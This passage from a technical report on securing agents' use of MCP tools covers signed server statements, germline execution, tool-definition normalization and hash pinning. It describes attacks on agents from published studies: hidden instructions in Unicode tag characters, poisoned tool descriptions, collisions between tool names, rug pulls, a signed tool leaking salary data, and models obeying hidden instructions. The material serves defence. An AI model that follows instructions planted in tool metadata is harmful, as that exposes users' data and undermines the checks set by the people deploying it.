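  "netAllowedHosts": ["tickets.example.com"],
  "signerKeyId": "reviewer-key-1",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The `clearance` is the most sensitive level of data that the server may handle. Each level has a numeric rank. In the default scheme, public is 0, internal 1, confidential 2 and restricted 3, with two more levels above. The host checks whether a server at level *s* meets a required level *r* by testing whether rank(*s*) ≥ rank(*r*). Hospitals and governments can use their own names for the levels.

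The signer creates the signature offline with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these fields, because a change to any of them makes the signature invalid.

The host keeps a fixed set of trusted public keys and records which clearance levels each key's owner may vouch for. In the strict edition of Enclawed's software, the host locks this set at startup, so an attacker who later takes control of the model can't use the model to add a key.

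When the agent wants to use a server, the host fetches the statement and makes these checks, refusing the server at the first failure:

1. The statement is well formed and describes an MCP server.
2. It contains a signature and identifies the signer's key.
3. The key is in the host's trusted set.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The key's owner may vouch for the clearance in the statement.
6. The signature matches the fields.
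7. The clearance is at least as high as the host requires.
8. If the statement lists permitted hosts, the server's address is one of them.

These checks prevent a server from raising its own clearance. Suppose the ticket server has a signed statement clearing it for internal data, but the support company requires clearance for confidential data. If the server's operator changes the field to `confidential`, the signature no longer matches and the sixth check fails. If the operator signs the new statement with their own key, the third check fails because the host doesn't trust that key. The operator might persuade a trusted signer to sign it, but if the host accepts that signer only for internal data, the fifth check fails. The operator needs a signature from someone the host trusts for confidential data, so the system depends on the quality of those signers' reviews.

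The eighth check ties a statement to a web address, or origin. Statements are public, so an attacker could copy the ticket server's statement and publish it unchanged on another site, where it would pass the first seven checks. The copy fails the eighth because the attacker's address isn't in `netAllowedHosts`, and the signature prevents the attacker from adding it. The check still depends on TLS to confirm that the host has reached `tickets.example.com`.

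Metere's own tests found a weakness here in an earlier version of the software. The list of hosts is still optional, and if a statement doesn't include one, a copy of that statement could pass all the checks at any address unless other network controls stop it. A company that uses the system should probably require the list.

In tests of the checks, the host accepted both valid statements and refused all 12 invalid ones, each for the expected reason. Metere also had a small language model, Llama 3.2, generate 14,378 different forged statements, and the host refused them all. The large number of forgeries adds little evidence, because the model had no trusted private key and couldn't produce a valid signature.

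The strict edition refuses to connect to a server that fails a check. The open edition warns but lets the host explicitly choose to proceed. Both record the decision in a log designed to reveal later tampering.

### Servers without a statement

Metere built the system so that Enclawed's agent could use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but Google doesn't publish a statement. Enclawed therefore ships with a signed extension that contains the address of Google's server and a list of the tools the agent may call. The server has already been approved through this extension, so the host can skip the eight checks, but it still logs the connection.

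In the case that motivated the design, the approval amounts to a signed entry in a local allowlist, and Google takes no part. This is a reasonable way to approve a server, but it means the system's use with Google is no evidence that outside operators will publish statements.

A published statement contains a version number but no hash of the server's code or tool definitions, so it stays valid if those change. It expires only when the signer's key does, and a host cannot check online whether that key has been compromised. Metere lists expiry dates and revocation as future work. A clearance also covers the whole server, so `read_ticket` and `refund_customer` would share one level. Metere relies on a separate list to restrict individual tools.

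### What a valid signature doesn't establish

A signature shows who vouched for a server or published its code, but not what the code does. In 2024, for example, releases of the compression software XZ contained a backdoor even though a maintainer of the project had signed them.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem using a signed MCP tool that extracts text from documents and is allowed to send them to an outside text-recognition service. When the agent uses the tool on a confidential salary sheet, hidden code keeps a copy in memory. When the agent later submits an invoice, the code attaches the salary sheet to the request. The signature is valid, the tool does its advertised job, and the destination is approved, but that service should not receive the salary data.

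Aun and colleagues ran this tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a system Meta released in May 2026 that restricts which files and network addresses a local tool can reach. It is different from the MCP-Guard detector described earlier. They ran three trials in each of seven configurations, and the tool leaked the data every time. The four configurations with the strongest network controls did block a cruder attack that sent data to an unlisted address. MCPGuard-Dynamic worked as designed, but it controls where a tool may send data, not which documents a request contains.

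Reviewing the code before approval doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers wrote 52 signed releases with hidden malicious code. An automated code scan flagged only one release once the researchers had disguised the code, and a short trial with decoy data flagged 28.

Their proposed defense, germline execution, limits the data a tool can see in case the tool is malicious. The host starts the tool in a clean process that never receives user data. For each call, it creates temporary copies of that process and gives each copy only the documents that its destination may see. It then deletes the copies, so nothing stays in memory for the next call.

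Suppose a call involves both the invoice and the salary sheet, and the text-recognition service may see only the invoice. One copy of the tool receives only the invoice and can contact the service. A second copy receives both documents and returns its result to the agent, but the host doesn't deliver anything it tries to send to the service. The hidden code still runs in both copies, but it can't leak the salary sheet because the copy that can contact the service never receives it.

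The main test had 51 attack cases, each run three times:

| Protection | Runs with a leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Valid signature and trusted publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The above, plus limits on files and destinations and labels on results | 51 (33.3%) |
| The above, plus a new process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution with a single copy for all destinations | 9 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 (0%) |

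In six of the 114 runs in the first row, the agent itself forwarded the protected data, so the malicious code wasn't to blame.

The researchers also had a language model write attacks, 91 of which worked without a defense. A list of approved destinations would stop the 71 that sent data to an attacker's address, but not the other 20, which used an approved destination. Germline execution prevented all 91.

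Aun and colleagues wrote or generated all these attacks themselves, so the leak rates don't measure how common such code is or how often real attacks would succeed. Their better evidence is a proof that, whatever the tool's code does, no destination can receive data from documents it isn't allowed to receive data from. The proof assumes that the copies are isolated, that the original process is free of user data and that the company has labeled its documents correctly. It doesn't cover information that a tool leaks through the timing of its requests.

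The slowdown is modest. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and a call that needed three took 97 milliseconds. In 780 calls to four unmodified MCP servers, every result matched the unprotected server's, except the time reported by a clock tool.

For the support company, the larger obstacle is that the host has to run the tool itself, and it can't copy a mail or ticket server that runs on someone else's machines. For remote servers, germline execution can only treat each reply as containing the most sensitive data the server may receive, which also blocks some legitimate uses. It also protects only against leaks, so it wouldn't stop a call to `delete_everything` that discloses nothing.

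### Who has to do the work

An allowlist requires the least cooperation, because one administrator can write it without involving the server's operator. GitHub can distribute the allowlist to Copilot users automatically, while companies that use Claude Code can install it with their usual device-management software. Most of the work is reviewing each server that someone requests. A private registry needs more upkeep, because the company must host a service that follows MCP's registry interface. The official registry's maintainers don't support running copies of their code for this purpose.

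Signed statements need many more people to take part. Server operators have to publish them, trusted signers have to review the servers, and each company has to decide whose signatures to accept. When Metere's paper appeared in June 2026, operators of public third-party servers didn't publish statements in Enclawed's format. Metere argues that they had no common standard to follow, and that a statement in one vendor's format is useful only to hosts that have already agreed to read it.

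Metere has therefore proposed the format as an addition to MCP. In June 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* listed the proposal as a draft and, as an open question, whether the protocol, the registry or a separate standard should deal with supply-chain integrity. An Internet-Draft by Sharif (a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force) describes another way to sign MCP messages and tool definitions. Until hosts settle on a format, a company that accepts only servers with signed statements will have very few public servers available. The support company has just two servers to approve, so it is better off with an allowlist.

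## Putting tool definitions into one safe form

After the support company approves its two servers, the host receives seven tool definitions from two operators. Two of the tools share the name `search`, one server may include annotations while the other doesn't, and a description may contain characters that a reviewer can't see. Normalization converts each raw definition into a local record, with the same fields and checks for every server. A policy can then refer to each tool by one name, and the reviewer and the model work from the same text.

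### The procedure

MCP doesn't define a format for such a record. A host or gateway could produce one as follows, using the specification's own rules for several of the steps:

1. Parse the definition strictly. Reject it if it has no name or input schema, or if the same key appears twice. Copy only the fields that the host uses.
2. Add the host's own identifier for the server that sent the definition.
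3. Check the tool's name and combine it with the identifier to form a local name. Reject the tool if another one already has that local name.
4. Check all the text for invisible and look-alike characters, including the text inside the input schema.
5. Check the schema for external references, excessive complexity and invalid header annotations.
6. Store the server's annotations as claims, and fill in the default for any that are missing.
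7. Replace the server's descriptions with the company's own, if it has written any.
8. Save the record with its fields in a fixed order, together with a copy of the original definition. The fixed order lets the host hash the record and detect later changes.

The first step matters because programs read irregular data differently. If a definition contains two descriptions, one program may keep the first and another the last, so a scanner could approve one description while the model receives the other. Zuplo's *MCP Capability Filter Policy*, the documentation for a commercial gateway, describes a similar precaution for requests. The gateway rejects a message with certain repeated keys, or with a key containing an unusual letter that some software treats as an ordinary one.

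Suppose the mail server marks its `search` tool as read-only, while the ticket server sends no annotations. The two records might look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "localName": "mail_search",
    "server": "mail",
    "serverToolName": "search",
    "description": "Find messages in the support mailbox.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
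      "required": ["query"]
    },
    "claimedHints": {
      "readOnlyHint": true, "destructiveHint": true,
      "idempotentHint": false, "openWorldHint": true
    }
  },
  {
    "localName": "ticket_search",
    "server": "ticket",
    "serverToolName": "search",
    "description": "Find support tickets.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
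      "required": ["query"]
    },
    "claimedHints": {
      "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true,
      "idempotentHint": false, "openWorldHint": true
    }
  }
]
```

The model receives only the local name, the description and the schema. When it calls `mail_search`, the host looks up the record and sends a call for `search` to the mail server.

### Names and collisions

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page recommends tool names of 1 to 128 characters that contain only unaccented English letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. It also recommends treating names as case-sensitive, so `search` and `Search` are different tools. A server can ignore these recommendations and still comply with the protocol, but the host can reject any name that doesn't follow them.

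Even valid names can collide. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports a 2025 survey of 1,470 servers in which 775 tools shared a name with a tool on another server. The most common was `search`, which 32 servers offered.

A collision can misroute a call if the host looks up tools by name alone. In a forum post titled *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a Cursor 0.48.2 user reported having connected servers for GitHub and the note-taking app Obsidian, both of which offered `get_file_contents`. When the user wanted an Obsidian note, Cursor called GitHub's tool, which returned an error because the call didn't include the required `owner`. The support agent's two `search` tools both accept a plain query, so a misrouted call would succeed without an error, and the ticket server would receive a query meant for the mailbox.

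An attacker can cause a collision by copying the name of a tool that the host already trusts, such as its own `read_file`. The definition needs no malicious text, so a text scanner has nothing to detect.

A prefix solves the problem if it comes from the host. A server can report its own name, but the name may not be unique, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns against using it for security decisions because the protocol doesn't verify it. If the support company's host built prefixes from reported names, a hostile server could report the name "mail" and its `search` would become `mail_search`. The host should instead take each prefix from the company's own settings, where it belongs to one approved address.

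The host also has to combine the two parts unambiguously. WeKnora, an open-source framework for searching documents with a language model, used the pattern `mcp_{service}_{tool}`, which is ambiguous whenever both parts can contain an underscore. For example, the tool `archive_search` on a server called `mail` and the tool `search` on a server called `mail_archive` would both become `mcp_mail_archive_search`. GitLab's *CVE-2026-30856* (2026), a security advisory, explains that a malicious server could exploit this naming pattern to overwrite a legitimate tool and redirect the model's calls. NVD's *CVE-2026-30856 Detail* lists versions before 0.3.0 as vulnerable. The support company can avoid the ambiguity by banning underscores in its server identifiers, so that the first underscore after the start of an identifier always marks its end. Rejecting duplicate local names, as in the third step,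 catches any collision that remains.

At the time of Microsoft's survey, OpenAI's agent library raised an error when two tools had the same name, while Claude Code added a prefix. Either is safer than silently choosing one tool. However, a prefix only ensures that the call reaches the tool the model named. The model can still pick `ticket_search` when it needed `mail_search`, especially if their descriptions are similar.

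### Characters a reviewer can't see

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that most programs display as nothing. The tag characters, a block that mirrors the ordinary keyboard characters, are the most useful of these to an attacker. Unicode introduced them to mark the language of a text and later deprecated that use, but they are still valid. A sentence written in tag characters is normally invisible on screen, but a program that sends the text to a model sends those characters too.

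Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested whether such a sentence would get past the usual defenses by building a malicious MCP server with eight attack techniques and connecting a real client to it. For each technique, a program recorded whether the malicious text arrived in the data a host gives its model, whether a keyword filter flagged it, and whether it appeared in an approval screen.

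All eight techniques delivered their text or tool name to the model's side of the connection. The defenses performed as follows:

| Technique | Got past the keyword filter | Hidden on the approval screen |
|---|---|---|
| Command in the tool's description | No | No |
| Rule about another tool | No | No |
| Instruction in tag characters | Yes | Yes |
| Request for credentials in an input's description | Yes | No |
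| Dangerous default value for an input | Yes | No |
| Name copied from a trusted tool | Yes | No |
| False recovery instruction in an error message | No | No |
| Description changed after approval | No | No |

Only the instruction in tag characters got past both defenses. The approval screen showed a harmless description of a code formatter, while the data for the model contained the same description followed by the hidden instruction. Rashidi repeated the test with three ways of building a server in Python and got the same results each time. Two of the three belong to the official software kit, so they aren't fully independent.

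The study simulated an approval screen that removed invisible characters, so it doesn't show which products have this weakness. Rashidi isn't aware of a mainstream client that makes such characters visible. The study also used no language model, so it doesn't show whether a model would have followed the hidden instructions.

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models trivia questions with hidden instructions to give a different answer. The instructions used either tag characters or a binary code made of two zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen. Without any hint about the hidden text, the models followed it at most 1.1% of the time when they could not run code, and between 0% and 11% of the time when they could run Python.

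The models followed hidden instructions far more often when they could run code and the system prompt pointed out the hidden characters. Under those conditions, Claude Opus 4 followed instructions in tag characters every time, except for a version with openly hostile wording. GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions in tag characters, but followed those in zero-width characters about 70% of the time. An attacker who controls a tool description could include such a hint, but probably only in visible text, where a reviewer might notice it. These models are older than the current ones, so the exact rates may have changed.

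A host can strip such characters, reject definitions that contain them, or display them to the reviewer. Stripping keeps the tool available but removes evidence that the server's operator tried to hide something. It can also damage legitimate text. Graves notes that some Indian scripts and many emoji need zero-width joiners to display correctly, and recommends removing only the patterns that can encode a message.

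Rejecting the definition is safer for tag characters, which a tool description has almost no reason to contain. The main exception is a few emoji, such as the flags of Scotland and Wales, and losing a tool over a flag does little harm. Displaying the characters helps in doubtful cases. Rashidi suggests a visible placeholder, like the empty box a web browser shows when its font lacks a character, but this only works if the reviewer knows what the box means and looks into it. A sensible combination is to reject tag characters, allow joiners in scripts and emoji that need them, and show a placeholder for any other invisible character.

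Look-alike characters, such as the Cyrillic "е" and the English "e", have different Unicode numbers. If the mail server spelled `delete_everything` with one Cyrillic letter, a rule blocking the normal spelling wouldn't match, and a reviewer would see no difference. Limiting names to the recommended characters prevents this. Descriptions are harder to restrict because a company may want them in Russian or Hindi, but the host can flag any word that mixes alphabets.

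Unicode's own normalization is not enough. NFKC, a common form, converts variants such as full-width letters to ordinary ones but leaves Cyrillic letters and tag characters unchanged. Rashidi's keyword filter applied NFKC and still missed the hidden instruction.

### Checking the schema

The input schema is written in JSON Schema, a language for describing which data is valid. Its `$ref` keyword lets one schema refer to another, either in the same definition or at a web address. If a host automatically fetched whatever the reference pointed to, a hostile server could make it contact machines inside the company's network. The server's operator could also change the referenced schema after a reviewer had approved the definition.

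The Model Context Protocol specification therefore forbids automatically fetching schema references from network addresses. A host may offer this as an option, but it must be off by default. The specification recommends limiting fetches to approved network hosts, or at least blocking private addresses, and setting limits on time and size. If validation fails because the host didn't fetch a reference, the host should reject the schema rather than treat the missing part as allowing any value. For example, if the ticket server's `refund_customer` kept its maximum amount in an external schema, a host that treated the missing schema as permissive would accept a refund of any size.

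Even a self-contained schema can use up the host's processing time. Keywords such as `anyOf` and `allOf` combine several schemas into one, and an attacker can nest them until checking a single call takes too long. The specification recommends limiting a schema's depth, the number of schemas inside it, or the time spent on validation, but gives no figures. Across 12,643 tools in Microsoft's survey, the median depth was 2, which covers inputs with a type and a description, and the deepest schema had 20 levels. A limit somewhat below 20 would probably affect very few tools.

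Schemas can also contain values that influence the model without giving it an instruction. One of Rashidi's techniques gave a test-running tool a default setting that turned off its safety restrictions, so an agent that accepts defaults would disable those restrictions without being told to. The reviewer should see every default value, and the host can delete any that the company doesn't want.

A server can add the annotation `x-mcp-header` to an input, which tells the client to copy that input's value into an HTTP header. A gateway can then read the value as easily as the tool's name. For example, the ticket server could mark the amount in `refund_customer`, so that a gateway could stop large refunds. The Model Context Protocol specification sets strict rules for these annotations:

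- The header name must not be empty or contain control characters such as line breaks, which an attacker could otherwise use to insert extra headers.
- Each header name must be unique within the schema, regardless of upper or lower case.
- The input must be a string, an integer or a true/false value, and the client must be able to find it by following property names alone.

If an annotation breaks a rule, a client that connects over HTTP must drop the whole tool from the list and should log the tool's name and the reason. It keeps the server's other tools. A client that runs the server on the same machine may ignore these annotations.

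A host should drop only the tool whose definition is invalid, so that a mistake in `refund_customer` doesn't also disable `read_ticket`. In a discussion of changes to the schema rules, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's records mention a bug in which one kind of schema broke every tool on a server.

A valid header annotation can still reveal private data, because network equipment can log headers. The specification tells developers not to mark inputs that hold passwords or personal information, but the host can't assume they comply. If the mail server marked the query of its `search` tool, customers' names could end up in those logs. The reviewer should therefore check which inputs a server has marked.

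### What annotations can and can't do

MCP has four annotations that describe a tool's behavior. Each is a true/false hint, and a server may leave any of them out:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may be destructive, not just additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False |
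| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with outside people or systems | True |

Under the defaults, a tool without annotations counts as one that can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. The only annotation in the mail server's definition of `create_draft` is that the tool isn't read-only, so a host that follows the defaults would treat saving a draft as potentially destructive. It might ask for confirmation every time until the company records its own judgment of the tool.

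A hint can't grant permission, because the server may supply a false one. If the mail server labeled `delete_everything` as read-only and the host skipped confirmation for read-only tools, the tool could empty the mailbox without any check. *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's official C# software development kit, says clients should never base tool-use decisions on annotations from untrusted servers.

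A host could reasonably make one exception and use hints to add restrictions. If an unfamiliar server marks a tool as destructive, showing a warning does little harm even if the hint is wrong. Permission to skip a check should come only from the company's own review, whose results the host records separately as policy labels.

According to a blog post from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, its maintainers disagreed about whether to include hints at all. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information that can't be trusted. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. The maintainers compromised by making every annotation a hint, requiring clients to distrust hints by default, and letting clients decide how far to trust each server.

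The compromise works best inside a single organization. A company that runs both the server and the host can use `readOnlyHint` to decide which calls need confirmation, since it controls both the label and the code. For a stranger's server, the hints are only informational. According to the blog post, most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust and make no finer distinction.

People still disagree about whether MCP needs more annotations. Five proposals were open when the post appeared, about a year after the first annotations, including one by GitHub and OpenAI for labels on trust and sensitive data. Companies often want this extra detail, while many developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as an obstacle and rely on sandboxing, which restricts what the agent can reach. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner questioned an early draft of one proposal because it was unclear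 what a client would do differently with the new labels. According to the post, a rule that is safe only when a label is true belongs in the software that enforces access.

### Replacing the server's descriptions

After these checks, a description in plain visible text can still mislead the model. The company can remove that text by writing its own description. Zuplo's gateway lets an administrator replace a tool's description and override its annotations while keeping its original name and schema. Replacing the description removes poisoned instructions, false rules about other tools and flattering language, including any that a scanner would miss.

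Zuplo, however, keeps the server's input schema, which can contain descriptions the server wrote. A poisoned "background" input in `read_ticket`, for example, would remain. The host should therefore replace the input descriptions too, and can hide optional inputs that the agent doesn't need. None of this changes the tool's code or the results it returns.

The main drawback is that a poor description can make the model use the tool less well. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) measured how often three small models called the same tool under three descriptions. On graph problems, Phi-4 called it in 45%, 92% or 77% of attempts, depending on the wording. Llama-3.1-8B varied much less, between 79% and 87%.

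*From Docs to Descriptions* tested which qualities of a tool description matter most, using GPT-4o-mini and 1,000 requests. The model chose a tool 17.8% of the time when its description clearly explained what the tool was for and when to use it, and 6.2% when the explanation was poor. It chose tools whose descriptions accurately matched their code 15.9% of the time, compared with 7.1% for less accurate descriptions. Adding an example can also help. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, GPT-4.1 used the version with an added example 47.3% of the time and the original 41.9%. A short, cautious rewrite that leaves out such details could therefore make the agent miss the right tool.

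But the server's own description may be poor, and a careful rewrite can improve it. *From Docs to Descriptions* examined 10,831 servers and found 3,449 cases in which the stated meaning of an input didn't match the code.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, automated the rewriting. Their system, also named TrustDesc, ignores the server's description and works from the tool's source code in three stages:

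1. It extracts the parts of the code that the tool uses.
2. A language model writes a description from that code. The system first removes comments and shortens long names, since an attacker could hide persuasive text in them.
3. An agent tests the description's claims by running the tool, and the system deletes any claim that turns out to be false.

In the third stage, the system corrected a mistake in a spreadsheet tool's description. The model had written that the tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula, but the tool returned an error when the agent tried a formula without one.

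Ye and colleagues tested the new descriptions on 208 tasks with 52 tools from 12 servers. An agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones. The gain is only seven or eight tasks, and half the tasks were based on the new descriptions, which may have slightly favored those descriptions. The result is therefore stronger evidence that rewriting needn't harm tool use than that it improves it. Generating each description with Gemini 3 Flash cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds.

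The system also removed the malicious or misleading wording from all seven published poisoned descriptions that the researchers tried. It is less reliable against an attacker who writes the code with the system in mind. When the researchers put misleading names in the code, the attack's success rate stayed between 44.7% and 67.4% over 15 rounds. An attacker who controls the code evidently keeps some influence over the description, though Ye and colleagues see the lack of a steady rise in the success rate as a sign of resilience.

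TrustDesc also needs the source code, which a company usually can't get for a server that someone else runs. The support company's mail and ticket servers are both remote, so a person would have to write the seven descriptions from the vendors' documentation and some trial calls. The description of `mail_search` could state that the tool searches only the mailbox and that `ticket_search` finds tickets. Because models react so differently to wording, the company should test the new descriptions on a sample of real requests with its own model, and again when it changes models.

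## Detecting changes after a tool has been approved

A reviewer approves a tool once, but the agent may use it for months. In a rug pull, someone makes a harmful change to a tool or its definition after the user has approved it. Security engineers call this kind of flaw a gap between time of check and time of use. *MCPXKIT* (2025) credits Invariant Labs with first describing the attack for MCP tools.

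MCP doesn't require a new approval when an approved tool's description changes. In one of Rashidi's tests, a server listed a harmless tool for approval, then returned a poisoned description under the same name when the client fetched the list again.

### What can change

A change to a tool's definition is the simplest to detect because the host receives the new text. A server's code can also change while the definition stays the same. If the server runs on the user's machine, the new code arrives as a package that the host can identify before running it. If the server is remote, its operator can change what a tool does at any time without sending the host anything to compare.

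An ordinary update can change a tool's behavior without changing its definition. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared two releases of MCP's reference Git server with the same relevant definition. The older release misread a certain input as a Git option and created a file, while the newer one rejected the input. They found a similar difference in the database server DBHub, where an older release changed data in read-only mode and a newer one refused. Both updates were improvements, but comparing definitions would also miss a change for the worse.

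Both of the support company's servers are remote. If the ticket vendor changed `refund_customer` to issue a full refund when a call omits the amount, the tool's definition might not change.

### Pinning a definition

Pinning a definition means recording a hash of the approved version and refusing anything that doesn't match. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length value. The same text always gives the same value, and in practice nobody can find a different text that matches it. A host can pin definitions as follows:

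1. When a reviewer approves a tool, put the server's definition into canonical form and hash it.
2. Store the hash with the approval, along with the server's address and the full definition.
3. Whenever the server sends a new list, put each definition into the same form and hash it.
4. If the hash matches the stored one, keep the tool available.
5. If it doesn't match, hide the tool from the model, refuse calls to it, and show the reviewer what changed.
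6. If the reviewer approves the new definition, replace the stored hash. Treat a tool with no stored hash as unapproved.

Suppose the mail server changes one sentence in the description of `create_draft` (the hashes here are invented and shortened):

```text
Approved:  "Save a reply as a draft. Does not send it."
Hash:      4c1e...a09b

Received:  "Save a reply as a draft. Sends it after one hour."
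Hash:      e7d2...5f38
```

The host hides `create_draft` because the hashes differ, and it doesn't need to understand either sentence to do so. The mail server's other tools stay available because each has its own hash. The reviewer then learns that drafts would be sent even if nobody had checked them.

The hash stored at approval and the hash computed later must come from the same procedure. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports that 34 of 781 stored hashes of server descriptions appeared out of date only because one program had stripped surrounding whitespace and the other had not. However, the procedure must not strip anything that the model would receive. If it removed invisible characters before hashing, an attacker could use them to add a hidden instruction without changing the hash.

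The hash should cover every field of the tool's definition: the name, title, description, icons, input schema, output schema and annotations. It should leave out the cache lifetime and page markers, which belong to the tool list. If the company has replaced the server's descriptions with its own, the host must still hash the original definition, because the local text won't change when the server's does.

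A hash that covers only part of a tool's definition can miss important changes. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. Version 0.1.35 added an input that lets the agent choose the command interpreter, so a rule written for one interpreter might no longer restrict what the agent can run. The scanner mcp-scan hashed only the description, and in the paper's test it gave no warning when only the schema changed.

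Even a full hash misses some changes. It covers an icon's address but not the image itself, and it doesn't cover a server's general instructions, which some hosts also give to the model. A host that uses those instructions should pin them separately. Pinning also shows only whether the current definition matches the first one, not whether the first one was misleading.

### When the host notices

A malicious server can change its tools without notifying clients. Even when a server does notify them, Rashidi points out, the notification only prompts clients to fetch the tool list again, not to ask the user for approval again.

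Without a notification, the delay in detecting a change depends on the cache lifetime. Suppose the host fetches the mail server's list at 9:00 with a lifetime of five minutes, and the server changes `create_draft` at 9:01. The host detects the change when it next needs the list after 9:05. Until then, the model works from the approved text, so a new description can't mislead it. However, its calls already reach the changed tool.

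A malicious server could set a very long lifetime to extend this period. In *TTL for List Results*, the proposal that introduced lifetimes, McCaffrey (2026) considers the risk minimal because clients may ignore the value. A host can enforce its own maximum. Model Context Protocol's caching rules also allow a host to use an expired list after a failed request. The host should limit how long it does this, since a server could otherwise delay the comparison by returning errors.

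The host should hash the response it's about to use, because a hostile server could send a different one to a separate monitoring program.

A definition can also change while a call is waiting for approval. Kim and Kang had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol prepare a call that omitted the recipient, as the tool's definition allowed. While the call waited for permission, the server changed the default recipient and announced the change. The software kept the old call, and all 12 calls held this way went to the new recipient. A host can prevent this by checking the definition's hash again just before sending a delayed call, provided the definition reflects the change.

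### ETDI's signed definitions

Pinning detects a change but doesn't show who made it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, that adds this information. The tool's provider gives each definition a version number, lists the permissions the tool needs, and signs the whole definition. The client then works through these checks:

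1. If the signature is invalid, it rejects the tool.
2. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks for approval.
3. If the version is newer than the approved one, it asks again.
4. If the version is the same but the hash differs, it logs possible tampering and asks again.
5. If the version is older, local policy decides whether to allow it, warn or block it.

In the OAuth version of the scheme, an identity provider verifies the identity of the tool's provider and issues a token tied to one version of the tool and its permissions, so an imitator can't present a tool as the mail vendor's without the vendor's credentials.

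Like other publisher signatures, ETDI's protect much less against the provider itself, which can change the code without issuing a new version. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the rug pull with a wallpaper tool whose provider changes the server's code so that it searches the user's documents, while the tool still reports its version as 1.0. If the signed definition is also unchanged, the tool passes every check above.

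To make such changes harder to hide, a tool's definition can include a hash of its API contract, which formally describes the requests and replies the tool exchanges with the service behind it. But the contract describes only the form of those messages, so the wallpaper tool could search the documents without changing its contract.

Bhatt and colleagues published demonstration code and argued that the design would stop these attacks, but they did not measure its effect on attacks or its speed. They list adoption by tool providers and clients as an open challenge. More than a year later, the tool definition in the current Model Context Protocol specification still has no field for a version, signature or hash. Plain pinning is easier to adopt because the server doesn't have to do anything.

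### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let an agent send email through Postmark. Someone had copied the code from Postmark's official repository and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry for JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked as advertised, and the only change in version 1.0.16 was an added line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

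The developer deleted the package from npm without answering Koi's questions, but installed copies kept running. Postmark confirmed that it had no connection with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm.

It's unclear how much harm the package did. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and guessed that some 300 organizations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and version 1.0.16 to September 17. If those dates are right, the harmless phase lasted only two days, which conflicts with Koi's description of the case as a betrayal of long-established trust.

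Pinning the definition would not have caught this change. The new line was in the code that sent the email, so the name, description and schema could stay the same, and the host would have computed the same hash before and after.

Pinning the package to an approved earlier version, such as 1.0.15, would have prevented 1.0.16 from installing automatically. Pinning to a digest, which is a hash of the package's files, is stricter because it doesn't rely on the registry to keep serving the same files under a version number. But either pin only blocks the update until someone approves it, and a reviewer would still have had to notice the new line. A user who first installed version 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious code.

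Different pins therefore catch different changes:

| Change | Definition hash | Package version or digest | Server address |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text or inputs in the definition | Catches it | Catches it if it comes with a new package | Misses it |
| New code in a local package, same definition | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Remote server moves to another address, same definition | Misses it | Doesn't apply | Catches it |
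| Remote server behaves differently, same definition and address | Misses it | Doesn't apply | Misses it |

### How often definitions change

Most tool changes are ordinary maintenance, and they are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. These figures cover each server's whole published history, so they don't give a monthly rate.

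Two other studies used the official MCP Registry, which records a server's description, packages and web addresses but not its tool definitions. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined 8,900 servers with more than one published version and found that 51.1% had changed at least one of those entries. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server's remote address had moved to a different host while its registry name stayed the same. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine migration from a takeover. Kraishan recommends pinning the host and the package digest.

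Bharti followed the registry for 89 days and found that 3.3% of servers changed their short registry description within 30 days. Among servers observed often enough to judge, about three quarters had entries that never changed in any way, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. If tool definitions follow a similar pattern, a few servers will cause most of the requests for renewed approval.

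### The cost of asking again

Ameur and colleagues measured this cost by comparing successive releases of 39 servers published between January 2025 and September 2026. They counted how often four different rules would have asked for approval of an existing tool again:

| When the host asks again | Requests |
|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 |
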